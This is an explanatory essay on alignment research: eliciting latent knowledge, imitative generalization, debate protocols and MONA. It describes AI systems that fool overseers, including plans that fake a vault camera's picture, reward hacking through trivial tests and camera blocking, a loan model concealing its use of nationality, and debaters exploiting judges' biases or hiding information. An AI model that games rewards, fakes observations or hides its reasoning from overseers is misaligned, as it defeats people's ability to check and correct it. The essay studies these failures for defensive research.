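Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gives a probability of 0.9 to each of several paraphrases of the statement that huskies are big fluffy dogs resembling wolves. Because the paraphrases are true or false together, the probability that all of them are true is still about 0.9. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. The calculation therefore depends on which statements are related. A network that generates statements could produce a long series that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with each statement related to its neighbours.

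The differences are large when z contains many statements. The probability that a thousand statements are all true, when each is 99% likely, is about 0.00004 if they are independent but about 0.99 if they are paraphrases of one statement.

People usually cope with many statements by considering a few at a time, and Irving wondered whether judgments about small groups could be enough to determine the probability of the whole set. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that they aren't enough in general. The events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3" each have a probability of one half, and any two of them happen together a quarter of the time, but all three can never happen together. If "1 or 4" replaces "2 or 3", the individual and pairwise probabilities stay the same, but all three events happen together a quarter of the time. An AI assistant trying to mislead people could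 show them the pairs and let them draw the wrong conclusion about the whole set.

Shah suggested having two AIs argue about the probability of z, repeatedly splitting z in half until they disagreed about a single sentence. Irving replied that he didn't know what such an argument would look like in a form people could judge. The probability of that single sentence still depends on the rest of z.

Scoring z as a whole would be useful, if it worked, because a single z would require the system to make the same assumptions in every conversation. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which the argument for a government stimulus assumes that supply responds strongly to prices and the argument for a higher minimum wage assumes that it responds weakly. A system could otherwise use whichever assumption suited the conversation, and nobody who saw only one conversation would notice.

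### The cost of the search

A safety method is competitive if a system trained with it needs few additional resources and performs nearly as well as the same system trained without it. Ordinary training fits one network to D. Imitative generalization has to find z* and also needs a model that predicts what people would conclude from any candidate the search might try. Christiano acknowledged in his original proposal that each part could be much harder than ordinary training, and that doing both together might cause further problems.

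The result also has to be good enough to use. Someone who has read a few pages of background won't forecast as well as someone who has practised on the data for years, and a network trained directly on the data may beat both. The dilemma in *Notes on Learning the Prior* is that z has to be rich enough to give people superhuman performance while they still generalise using their own judgment. Its picture of success is someone who can consult Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question.

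Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve concrete machine-learning problems like this unless they proved impossible. He at first imagined z as something much larger than a neural network, with a second model producing pieces of it on request. About a year later, he thought z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Irving also thought z would probably end up being the weights.

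### Follow-up work

If z looks like the network's weights, imitative generalization starts to resemble interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Barnes had already compared imitative generalization to "microscope AI", a proposal associated with the researcher Chris Olah in which people would train a model, examine what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the model as an agent. Imitative generalization would search directly for an object that people can understand, while microscope AI tries to extract one after training.

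OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images that show what the neurons in several vision networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team that built it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with it. This is small but encouraging evidence that people can learn from a network's internals, at least in subjects suited to human vision.

Enthusiasm for the full method seems to have faded quickly. Barnes said on Filan's podcast in 2021 that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, though one could describe versions that would do roughly the right thing but were hopelessly impractical. *Notes on Learning the Prior* has a section called "Is it time to give up?", and its author was unsure. Researchers still referred to the idea in June 2026, but nobody appears to have published a large-scale test of it.

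The closest thing in current practice is prompt optimization. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, one language model attempts tasks while a second sees the attempts and their rewards and proposes better instructions for the first. The process repeats, and each round keeps the instructions that score best. If exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns reward, the second model will tend to write an instruction to exploit it, in plain English that a person can find and delete. The paper calls this "legible learning", because training changes readable text and not the model's weights.

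This work shows that a search over text can find useful strategies, one thing imitative generalization needs. *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such searches as a practical alternative to fine-tuning, but adds that existing methods often trade off the quality of the signal guiding the search against the computation required.

But these prompts are written for a language model, whose weights already hold a vast amount of knowledge. The text only has to supply knowledge the model lacks or steps it wouldn't take unprompted. A manual for people would also have to supply most of what is in the weights, and the experiments on prompts don't test whether text can do that.

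## Why people may be unable to use the model they are given

The vault's owner wants to know about a diamond, so a manual will help only if some of its entries relate to diamonds. The search for the manual, z, doesn't guarantee this. Ideally, z would teach people something new about, for example, transistors and leave their ideas of "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. Christiano and colleagues worry that the best predictive model may not include either idea. People who adopted it could still predict what the camera will show, which is all the agent needs, but might be unable to work out anything else.

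The search might keep a variable labelled "diamond" but change its role to one that improves prediction. That would be as bad as losing the label, or worse if nobody noticed.

People could reject such a model and improve their own understanding through ordinary science, sped up by AI assistants. But this may be too expensive. A stronger successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, may well be cheaper to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. People who insisted on explanations would then fall behind those who didn't. Christiano and colleagues concede that groups of people doing science might be able to learn anything that gradient descent can, but they didn't see how to show it.

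Another possibility is to use incomprehensible models only for narrow subjects, such as transistors, and to keep human concepts for everything else. They set this hope aside because they were considering the worst case, in which AI systems quickly build broad models that nobody understands, and these models are so useful that somebody has a strong economic reason to rely on them.

### Why the search leaves out the link

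Suppose z is a manual that predicts the footage well but in unfamiliar terms. Let b be a statement that links those terms to a human concept, such as "there is a diamond on the pedestal whenever these variables stand in this relation". Then b is one small piece of c, the map from the AI's model to the human one.

Christiano noticed, while looking for ways in which imitative generalization could fail, that a statement like b can make a manual less plausible without making its predictions any better. The score adds plausibility to fit, so including b changes it by

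log P_H(b | z) + Σᵢ [ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z, b) − log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) ]

Here xᵢ is the earlier footage and the planned actions in the i-th clip, and yᵢ is the footage that follows. The first term comes from the rule that the probability of z and b together is P_H(z) multiplied by P_H(b | z). A probability is at most one, so this logarithm is at most zero.

The sum measures how much b improves people's predictions. If z already contains everything people need to calculate the footage, learning which variables amount to a diamond doesn't help them, and the sum is zero. So b lowers the score unless people who had read z were already certain of b, in which case the score stays the same.

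Suppose, with invented numbers, that stating b takes 10,000 yes-or-no choices, and that z gives its readers no idea how any of them should go. They would give b a probability of 2^−10,000. With logarithms to base 2, so that scores are in bits, the comparison might look like this:

| Contents of the manual | Plausibility | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | −1,000,000 | −5,000,000 | −6,000,000 |
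| z with the correct link | −1,010,000 | −5,000,000 | −6,010,000 |
| z with a wrong link of the same length | −1,010,000 | −5,000,000 | −6,010,000 |

The search favors z alone. Requiring every manual to include some link wouldn't solve the problem, because the correct link and the wrong one have the same score.

The weak point in this derivation is the claim that b adds nothing to the fit. P_H describes what people would predict, and people can't carry out every calculation that z makes possible. A link could give them a shortcut: someone who learns that certain variables amount to a robber can guess that the robber will head for the door, without following each variable separately. If the data contained a million clips, a 10,000-bit link would offset its own length by saving only a hundredth of a bit per clip.

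The derivation is strict only when people, with their assistants, can use z about as well as a machine could. However, imitative generalization is competitive only if people are roughly this good at using z. The better the method works at prediction, the less the search favors including the link.

### What people say about diamonds

The footage also shows people, and one of them might look at the pedestal and say that the diamond is still there. A good manual has to predict such remarks, so it may seem that including a link to diamonds would help after all.

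If z predicts sounds and images from some lower level, remarks about diamonds are just more sounds to predict, and the link still adds nothing. The model of bouncing atoms that Christiano described to Filan could even predict a person confirming that a picture shows a cat.

Suppose instead that z is incomplete and its readers need help predicting what people will say. Two links might help. One picks out the variables that show whether the diamond is there, and the other picks out those that show whether a person looking at the pedestal would think it is. Imagine 1,000 clips in which somebody reports on the diamond. The report is right in 990, and in the other ten a fake has fooled the speaker.

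Readers who use the first link can predict each report with 99% confidence. They lose about 14 bits over the 990 correct reports and about 66 over the ten mistaken ones. Readers who use the second link can be 99.99% confident every time, and they lose less than one bit in total. If the two links are equally plausible, the second wins by about 80 bits. (These numbers are invented too.)

Readers could catch up by extending the first link to cover how fakes fool people. But this would have to include how people form beliefs from what they see, and once readers have that, they can predict the reports without knowing where the diamond is.

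Removing the ten mistaken clips would only make the two links fit equally well, because what is true and what people would say would then agree in every clip.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a formula for the second kind of link, which replaces the map c with an indirect one:

c*(s′) = P( s | O(s) = O′(s′) )

The function c* uses the AI's model only to produce the video O′(s′), and then returns what a person who saw this video would believe had happened. If the AI's model predicts a perfect fake, c gives a world with a fake, whereas c* gives a world with a diamond. Researchers call a question-answering component that relies on c a direct translator, and one that relies on c* a human simulator.

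People already have P and O, which make up their own view of the world. Once they can predict the video, they need no further information to apply c*, so the manual doesn't have to supply any.

### A world made of cells

Christiano and colleagues make the problem more precise using the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. Its world is a flat grid of cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

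In the example, people live in this world but can't see individual cells. They see only the total number of live cells in large areas, 1,000 cells by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, which they know by how these counts change:

- An A has four cells and stays where it is.
- A D has five cells and moves diagonally.
- An E has 13 cells and moves along a row or column.
- "Active" is a catch-all for anything that grows and shrinks unpredictably. Something active emits a D on about 2% of steps.

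The predictor uses the real rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the whole grid, discards the histories that don't match the counts so far, and predicts the next counts from the rest. It has no variable for objects of any kind.

People might ask whether there will be a D at position (5, 11) at time 34. The cell model settles this question. A D is what players of the game call a glider, which at one moment looks like this, with # for a live cell:

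```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps, a glider has the same shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. The probability that a glider is at (5, 11) at time 34 is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories in which one is there then. If 100 equally likely histories remain and 70 of them have a glider there, the probability is 70%.

Someone who has the cell model but doesn't know the pattern can't carry out this sum. They can ask about any particular cells and predict every count, but they can't ask about the D, because no setting of any single variable in the model means "D".

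Their usual way of recognising a D won't make up for this. Suppose that in the other 30 histories two unrelated changes happen to lower one count by five and raise its neighbour by five, just as a D would by crossing from one area into the next. People who see those counts will conclude that a D has passed. The cell model represents the two cases differently, but it predicts the same counts for both.

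People often say that gliders in the Game of Life exist on a higher level than cells. In *Ontology in the Game of Life*, the philosopher Steinhart needs an explicit construction in set theory to make this precise, which the rules for cells don't provide by themselves.

### How the cost of the link grows

A glider is tiny, so its pattern takes only a few bits to write down. The number of bits needed changes as objects get bigger, and Christiano and colleagues compare two such counts.

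Translating requires the pattern for each object, and a pattern's length grows in proportion to its number of cells. Imitating people requires an account of how people think objects behave, which also gets longer as objects grow, but more slowly, because people don't think about each cell of a huge spaceship.

Suppose describing a pattern takes one bit per cell, and describing people's reasoning takes 5,000 + 10√n bits, where n is the number of cells in a typical object. These numbers are invented, and only the shapes of the two curves follow the original comparison.

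| Cells in a typical object | Bits to write down its pattern | Bits to describe how people reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |

Translation is less demanding than imitation until objects reach about 5,800 cells, when the order reverses. Computing time follows the same pattern. Finding an object in the grid means checking every cell of its pattern, while the time needed to check whether people's observations fit their ideas grows more slowly than the object's size. This slower growth assumes that people in a world of larger objects would also observe it more coarsely.

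The comparison shows only that translation can be the more demanding option. The description of a pattern grows in proportion to the pattern's size only if the pattern has no regularities that would shorten it. Diamonds are a poor example because a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, so a few lines would be enough to pick one out in a model of atoms. Picking out a living person would take far more lines.

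It's also possible that describing c would save as many bits as it uses. The AI's model W′ and the map c together mostly determine the human model W, so describing W takes few extra bits once W′ and c have been described. Christiano doubted that this saving would be enough. He suggested in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that people might arrive at their view of the world more or less by looking for simple models that predict well. If so, a plain preference for simple models already picks out W in few bits, and there's no particular reason why specifying W through c should take as few. But he said that the whole argument felt shaky and that somebody should check it against detailed examples.

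### Lower-level, higher-level and messy mismatches

In the Game of Life, the AI's concepts are lower-level than the human ones. The same would be true of an AI that described the world as atoms, or as fields that change from moment to moment, when people think in terms of solid objects. Suppose the owner of a chair asks such an AI whether the chair is the same one that was there a minute ago. The AI's model may contain nothing that stays the same for a minute. The answer should still be yes if the chair looks the same for the ordinary reason, that nobody has touched it, and no if somebody has swapped it for a carefully chosen replacement.

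An AI's world model may also leave out things people care about. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies. The forecasts might be excellent even though they don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. People who care about those individuals would have to infer facts about them from principles that don't mention them.

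The authors are far more worried about mismatches too messy to count as either. An AI's rules for how to think could be so mixed up with its beliefs about particular things that nobody could separate them. Its model might follow an enormous tangle of correlations that capture something real but have no levels. People might lack the language even to describe such a model, and might not recognise its contents as concepts.

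Physics gives clear examples, but the authors don't think a deep disagreement about physics is very likely, and they think it would be one of the easier cases. Scientists are good at working out how a new description of matter accounts for the objects in an old one, and the correct translation would probably stand out. A messy mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones would have neither advantage. As evidence that such a mismatch is possible, the authors point to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the computations but not many others. They thought it equally possible that these models mostly use human concepts nobody has located yet, or that part of what they do is alien and has no short explanation.

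Sometimes the human concept is faulty. In another of their examples, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people can explain this only by miasma, the AI should say miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern they attribute to it. If a poisoner had instead targeted each person on the guest list, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness was the same. They treat these answers as a matter of intuition, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle many questions.

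Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. If a concept has no counterpart in that model, there is no most probable value to report, and they do not say what an honest answer would then be.

### Whether any network would learn such a model

Christiano first illustrated the missing link with an AI that simulates the world down to its atoms. The simulation includes the computer that stores the training data, and the AI reads the data directly from that simulated computer, so it never has to learn anything else about how atoms relate to larger things.

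Looking more closely, he found this story inconsistent, because the AI's own computer is part of the world it has to simulate. No computer can run a detailed simulation of its own atoms along with everything around it, so the AI would have to model at least some of the world in a rough, high-level way.

He thought the difficulty remains after this correction. An AI that approximates still has to choose the terms of its approximation, and these could be lower-level than people's, or alien and easier to compute with. This seems right, but the correction weakens the argument. In a model of every atom, the concept of a person would serve only as a label. A model built to save computation will contain summaries of some kind, and since people are a large and fairly predictable part of the world, one of those summaries may resemble the concept of a person. Whether it does depends on what networks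 learn, so the argument can no longer be settled by reasoning alone.

Christiano and colleagues use stories like this one because their research method is, as they describe it, a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an AI. The breaker describes a world in which that method might fail, and the builder says what a good result would be in that world. The breaker then describes a bad result that the same training could produce. The builder can still win by showing that the breaker's world contradicts itself, as the atomic simulation did, or that training would find the good result. Otherwise the builder needs a new proposal.

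The breaker's failures must be clear. The AI must understand a question about something as concrete as whether a diamond is in a room, know the right answer, and still give one that is plainly wrong. Borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces a diamond one atom at a time over many years, don't count.

They accept this high standard because a method that works for AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. The standard also lets them reject an idea much faster than they could by running an experiment. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that eliciting latent knowledge has a solution that meets the standard.

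Many people who heard about this approach objected that no neural network would learn the models in the stories, because networks don't simulate physics from the bottom up or derive everything they know from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed that real networks would be messier, but he expected powerful ones to take many steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence, or modelling physics at some level of detail. If a safety method fails when an AI consists entirely of such steps, he saw little reason to expect it to work when they are mixed with others. No method that he knew of relied on an AI being complicated. A larger and messier network is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand in every part.

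This reply is a good reason to distrust a method that fails in a simple case, but a much weaker reason to expect the failure in practice. Christiano and colleagues suggest that messiness could at least delay the failure. In their example, which they call a caricature, a method that breaks down at a billion parameters when the AI is one tidy model might keep working up to a trillion when it isn't, because most of those parameters wouldn't belong to any single model. A delay of that size could still matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use a particular system.

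### Recognising the right link

People who have the model can examine it, and this might be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns the results into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules themselves. Matching parts of the simulation to everyday things could be much quicker, perhaps a few years' work, and the correct match might "click into place" once somebody found it.

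In terms of the score, this is the hope that P_H(b | z) is close to one once people have studied z for long enough. The link would then carry almost no penalty. The score would still not favor including it, but that would hardly matter, because people could work it out for themselves.

For small objects in the Game of Life, this hope is reasonable. People there know that a D has five cells and moves diagonally, and there are only 126 ways to fill five cells of a three-by-three square. Someone with the cell model could place each of these on an empty grid, run it for four steps and see whether the same shape reappears one cell along a diagonal. Sixteen would pass, all of them gliders, each in one of four shapes and one of four directions.

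Larger objects are harder to find in this way. If an E fits into a box of five cells by seven, there are about 1.5 billion ways to place its 13 live cells, and a computer could try them all. That would be impossible for an object of a million cells, so people would have to find the pattern by some cleverer method.

People would also need a way to tell that they had found the right link. The indirect map c* agrees with everything they can observe, because it works backwards from what they would observe. A link that fits all the evidence may therefore still be wrong, so "obvious" has to mean more than a good fit. The paper acknowledges that it has no exact account of what the correct link is, or of why one should exist. In its picture, the AI's model predicts well because it corresponds to reality in some way, and so does the human model. Going from the AI's model to reality, and from there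 to the human model, should then connect the two.

For this reason, they wanted a procedure that a team of people could follow for any model they might receive, even if nobody would ever have time to carry it out in full. Hoping that people would recognise the link when they saw it wasn't enough. Without a procedure, people with a perfect predictive model would still need a way to get information about diamonds from it.

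### What a correct link would leave out

Even the correct map c discards information. Suppose an AI's model contains bacteria, but people have never heard of them. Translated into human terms, an infection becomes "Alice is sick", which looks like chance because people in this example find sickness unpredictable. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers a more worrying version, in which the AI's plan involves building machines too small for people to have any concept of them. The translation might show people in full control of their affairs even though the machines could overpower them at any time or were already influencing their decisions.

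Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but later came to think, tentatively, that it probably isn't, because things that people can't understand do harm only through consequences that they can understand. Suppose the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that everyone had taken to be random, so that people end up choosing to make more paperclips. People could object to this without understanding the machines, as long as they learned that the supposedly random events were all biased towards paperclips. An AI that had planned the interference would have to represent that fact in some form.

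The AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades to appear. In that case, he argued, the AI must be relying on more abstract reasoning about what the machines will eventually do, and people would need access to that reasoning too. He thought this was a serious problem, but not one caused by a mismatch between concepts.

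## Overseeing plans that people cannot check

The vault's owner has to approve or reject a plan of 4,000 actuator commands found by the vault's search. One stretch of commands exploits a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered. Under conditions that look harmless, those commands corrupt the memory of the computer behind the camera, so the screen keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. Christiano and colleagues mention an attack of roughly this kind, though the thief and the number of commands are invented here.

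### Actions, video and extra sensors

The owner can read the commands and see exactly what the vault will do. That is enough to catch a crude plan, such as putting a photograph over the lens. But working out the consequences of a list of voltages and timings takes knowledge about transistors that the owner lacks.

The predicted video shows a plan's consequences as far as the camera will record them. If the predictor is accurate, the owner can reject every plan that ends with a visibly empty pedestal. For the transistor plan, the video shows a diamond, which is what the camera will record, so a better predictor would produce the same video.

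The owner could add a second camera on a separate computer, a scale under the pedestal and a guard who looks in every hour. Engineers add sensors like this to guard against accidents. If three sensors each fail independently on one day in a hundred, all three fail together on one day in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to a search that ranks plans by what all the sensors will report, because a plan that fools every sensor scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. The search will find such a plan if one exists and scores highest. Extra sensors reduce the number of plans that can fool them all, perhaps to zero, but the owner can't tell whether it has reached zero.

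Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because the sensors may fail against a capable enough system. They also dislike the idea of people needing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The possibility of failure matters much more to researchers who want a method that always works than to someone deciding about one vault this year.

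### Asking AI assistants

The owner might ask other AI systems to examine the plan. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants, which may break them down further. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Both methods depend on breaking the question into pieces small enough for a person to judge directly.

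*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can quickly check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

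A debate about the vault might go equally well. An assistant that knew about the transistors could point to the dangerous commands, and the owner could try them on a spare computer. But this works only if an assistant knows about the transistors and can turn that knowledge into a test the owner understands.

A dishonest debater can prevent this by breaking an easy question into pieces that neither side can settle. Its opponent may know that the argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one AI breaks a claim into subclaims and a second gives each a probability. The first AI must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the first can't do this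 reliably, so it loses on average. But sound arguments also lose if small changes in the probabilities would overturn them.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve the guarantee so that it holds for each question and not just on average. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Say there are 99 papers, and an AI asserts that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, and an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of exposing an error. If the AI had asserted that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. In the new protocol, the opponent wins outright by showing that an argument is this fragile.

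When the subclaims themselves need debating, each level multiplies the reduction in work. With a one in four chance at each of three levels, catching a lie takes on the order of 4³ = 64 debates, whereas checking every branch would take 99³, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. These guarantees assume that people judge the final questions correctly.

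Real judges are less dependable. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used padding, jargon, faulty logic or an early framing meant to stick, while keeping to the facts of the story. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single technique had a statistically significant effect. The team kept only speeches that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary rhetoric. But training an AI to win debates would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way.

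Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose among several true arguments that would all win, and use that choice to convey something else to the judge. In a mathematical model from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without changing who wins. Chen, Kalai and Xi object in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. They study proofs that a single AI could give to a weak checker, under certain conditions on how the proof uses human judgment.

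### Knowledge that no argument reproduces

Christiano's main doubt about assistants would remain even if all these problems went away. He and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and explain whatever they can, but training may still find things that nobody can explain in steps.

Human intuition has a milder form of this problem. Someone may feel sure that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards will fall before another, even though the only reason they can give is that such feelings have usually been right. Christiano suggested in 2020 that much of what AI systems learn could be like this. An assistant can't repeat gradient descent's entire search each time somebody asks a question, and the search produces too many intermediate results to store in the assistant's weights. So it may not be possible to split the search into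 pieces that assistants could do one at a time.

Knowledge can be well founded and still impossible to argue for. For example, an adjustment might improve the vault's predictions by a millionth of a bit per video clip. Over a billion clips, that adds up to 1,000 bits, which is overwhelming evidence for the adjustment. Someone who studied a thousand clips would see a gain of only a thousandth of a bit, which is negligible evidence.

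Debate could still confirm the total. The two sides could narrow their disagreement from the whole sum to half of the clips, and so on, down to one clip that a person can score. Christiano and colleagues mention a form of debate in which AIs propose whole models and people test them against the training data. People would then know that the model predicts well, but they still wouldn't know how its terms relate to the diamond.

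This is an argument that such knowledge could exist, but nobody has shown how common it is. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training in mathematics where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, so methods like debate can work at scale. But proofs are designed to consist of small, checkable steps, so mathematics is about the easiest case for these methods.

### Opaque plans and misleading plans

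A plan is opaque when people lack the concepts to follow it, but an opaque plan doesn't have to mislead anybody. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They couldn't follow the reasoning, but the final position showed truthfully who had won. Some misleading plans are easy to follow. For example, anyone who reads the instruction to put a photograph over the lens will understand it. The transistor plan is both opaque and misleading, which is why the owner doesn't catch it.

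Opacity comes from a difference in concepts, but misleading plans can come from how the search chooses, even if no part of the system is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the search considers ten million plans, and ten of them would fake the camera's picture, perhaps only because their actions happen to corrupt its memory in the right way. An owner who picked a plan at random would get a fake one time in a million. But the search picks the plan with the highest score, so if the fakes outscore all the other plans, as the photograph outscored the bolted doors, it is certain to return a fake.

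These made-up figures also show why a larger search needs more checks. A check that catches 90% of fakes leaves one of the ten, and the search returns that one. A second, independent check of the same quality would probably remove it. But a search a thousand times larger starts with 10,000 fakes, and getting down to one would take four such checks.

The distinction affects how much an owner can learn from past plans. Suppose the owner has opened the vault after each of a thousand opaque plans and found the diamond every time. If opacity is the only problem, this is good evidence that the next plan will work too. It is much weaker evidence if the search has since become powerful enough to find plans that fake success, because it will now select those plans.

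### Running only plans that people can endorse

The owner could refuse the 4,000 commands and let the vault do only things whose merit people can see beforehand. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a training method in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward, now and later:

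r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA trains it to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If an action's benefits come later, in a way that the overseer didn't foresee, the agent earns nothing extra for it. The overseer therefore doesn't have to recognise a harmful plan. It is enough that the plan's early steps don't look useful.

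The team compared the two methods in three small environments, giving both the same feedback. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Under ordinary RL, it learned to score very well by writing trivial tests and poor programs. The MONA version scored lower in training but did better on thorough tests that the team had held back.

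In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary RL never mentioned nationality, but its summaries sounded more favourable for some nationalities than for others, and its decisions matched that tone. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and performed about as well as possible without it.

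Farquhar and colleagues had penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalty may not be why the model hid that information. In one run they reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, resembles the vault. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and collects the reward twice. In the released results for a neural-network agent, ordinary RL led to this behaviour 91.5% of the time. MONA never led to it, and its agent completed the task properly 99.9% of the time.

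That agent had an ideal overseer, which based its approval on an exact calculation of how useful each action was to a well-behaved agent. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this overseer with models that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent did not tamper, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. These short runs don't show whether tampering would return with more training.

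Under MONA, an agent can still gain from a single action that looks better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. The vault's search proposes all 4,000 commands at once, so the owner would have to divide them into steps small enough to evaluate. Approval must also not depend on results. When the team had a frozen copy of the loan model make the decision and based approval on the outcome, the hidden use of nationality came back. Approval from better forecasters has a similar weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and never tell the overseer why.

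The method also lowers performance. An agent trained this way would probably never learn Move 37, because no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, whose potential for harm they consider limited, and recommend better monitoring first. They think MONA may become necessary once people can no longer count on noticing and correcting bad behaviour.

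### Whether developers can afford to refuse

Christiano and colleagues worry that if opaque plans work very well, somebody may use them despite the risk. They have the same worry about incomprehensible models. In Christiano's earlier formulation, for each strategy that a dangerous AI might pursue, people need one that is equally effective in the short run but good for people in the long run. They also need to be able to recognise that strategy in order to use it.

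Some evidence supports this worry. Move 37 helped win a game against one of the world's best players. Li and colleagues say that one of the core drivers of recent AI progress is rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Those rewards go to whatever works, whether or not anyone understands why. In the loan environment, the agent that followed the rules gave up a real advantage in accuracy.

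In the programming environment, by contrast, the agent that was free to use any strategy wrote worse programs and scored higher only on a measure it could influence. A company that trained its AI this way would get bad software despite the high scores. Judging a plan is also usually easier than thinking of one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA agents could still far exceed human ability.

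The claim that cautious developers will lose therefore seems strongest where success is hard to fake, as in winning games or making money, and weaker where an AI can influence how its success is measured. But a plan can succeed by a measure the AI hasn't influenced and still do damage that nobody measures. How much refusing opaque plans would set back a leading developer is unknown, and results from two-step tasks and a small grid can't settle it.

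### Why mundane questions may be enough

Christiano and colleagues want people to be able to use opaque plans safely. If the owner could find out truthfully whether the camera is showing the room, a search that used this answer would no longer favour plans that fake the picture.

The same idea can apply to far more powerful systems. When people watch a prediction in which everybody looks well, they assume that the AI kept people safe, that those people went on with their lives, and that working cameras recorded it. But the camera might be facing a moving picture, or the people might be automata or actors trained to look happy. In each case, the scene looks normal only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. People need answers that let them distinguish the simple explanation from all the others.

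The answers can leave much unexplained. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain cause him to say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. The authors would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people ordinarily have no better account of such choices. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris". The explanation that he answered from what he learned at school would then be plainly false, and a method that gave it would have failed.

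They think answers of this kind may be enough because people who are safe can put off the harder questions. People can ask whether they will be alive, fed and thinking clearly tomorrow, without deciding today whether some distant future is good. They can leave the next decision to their future selves, who can do the same. Meanwhile the AI would protect them, gather resources and keep their options open. Borderline cases matter less than one might expect, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

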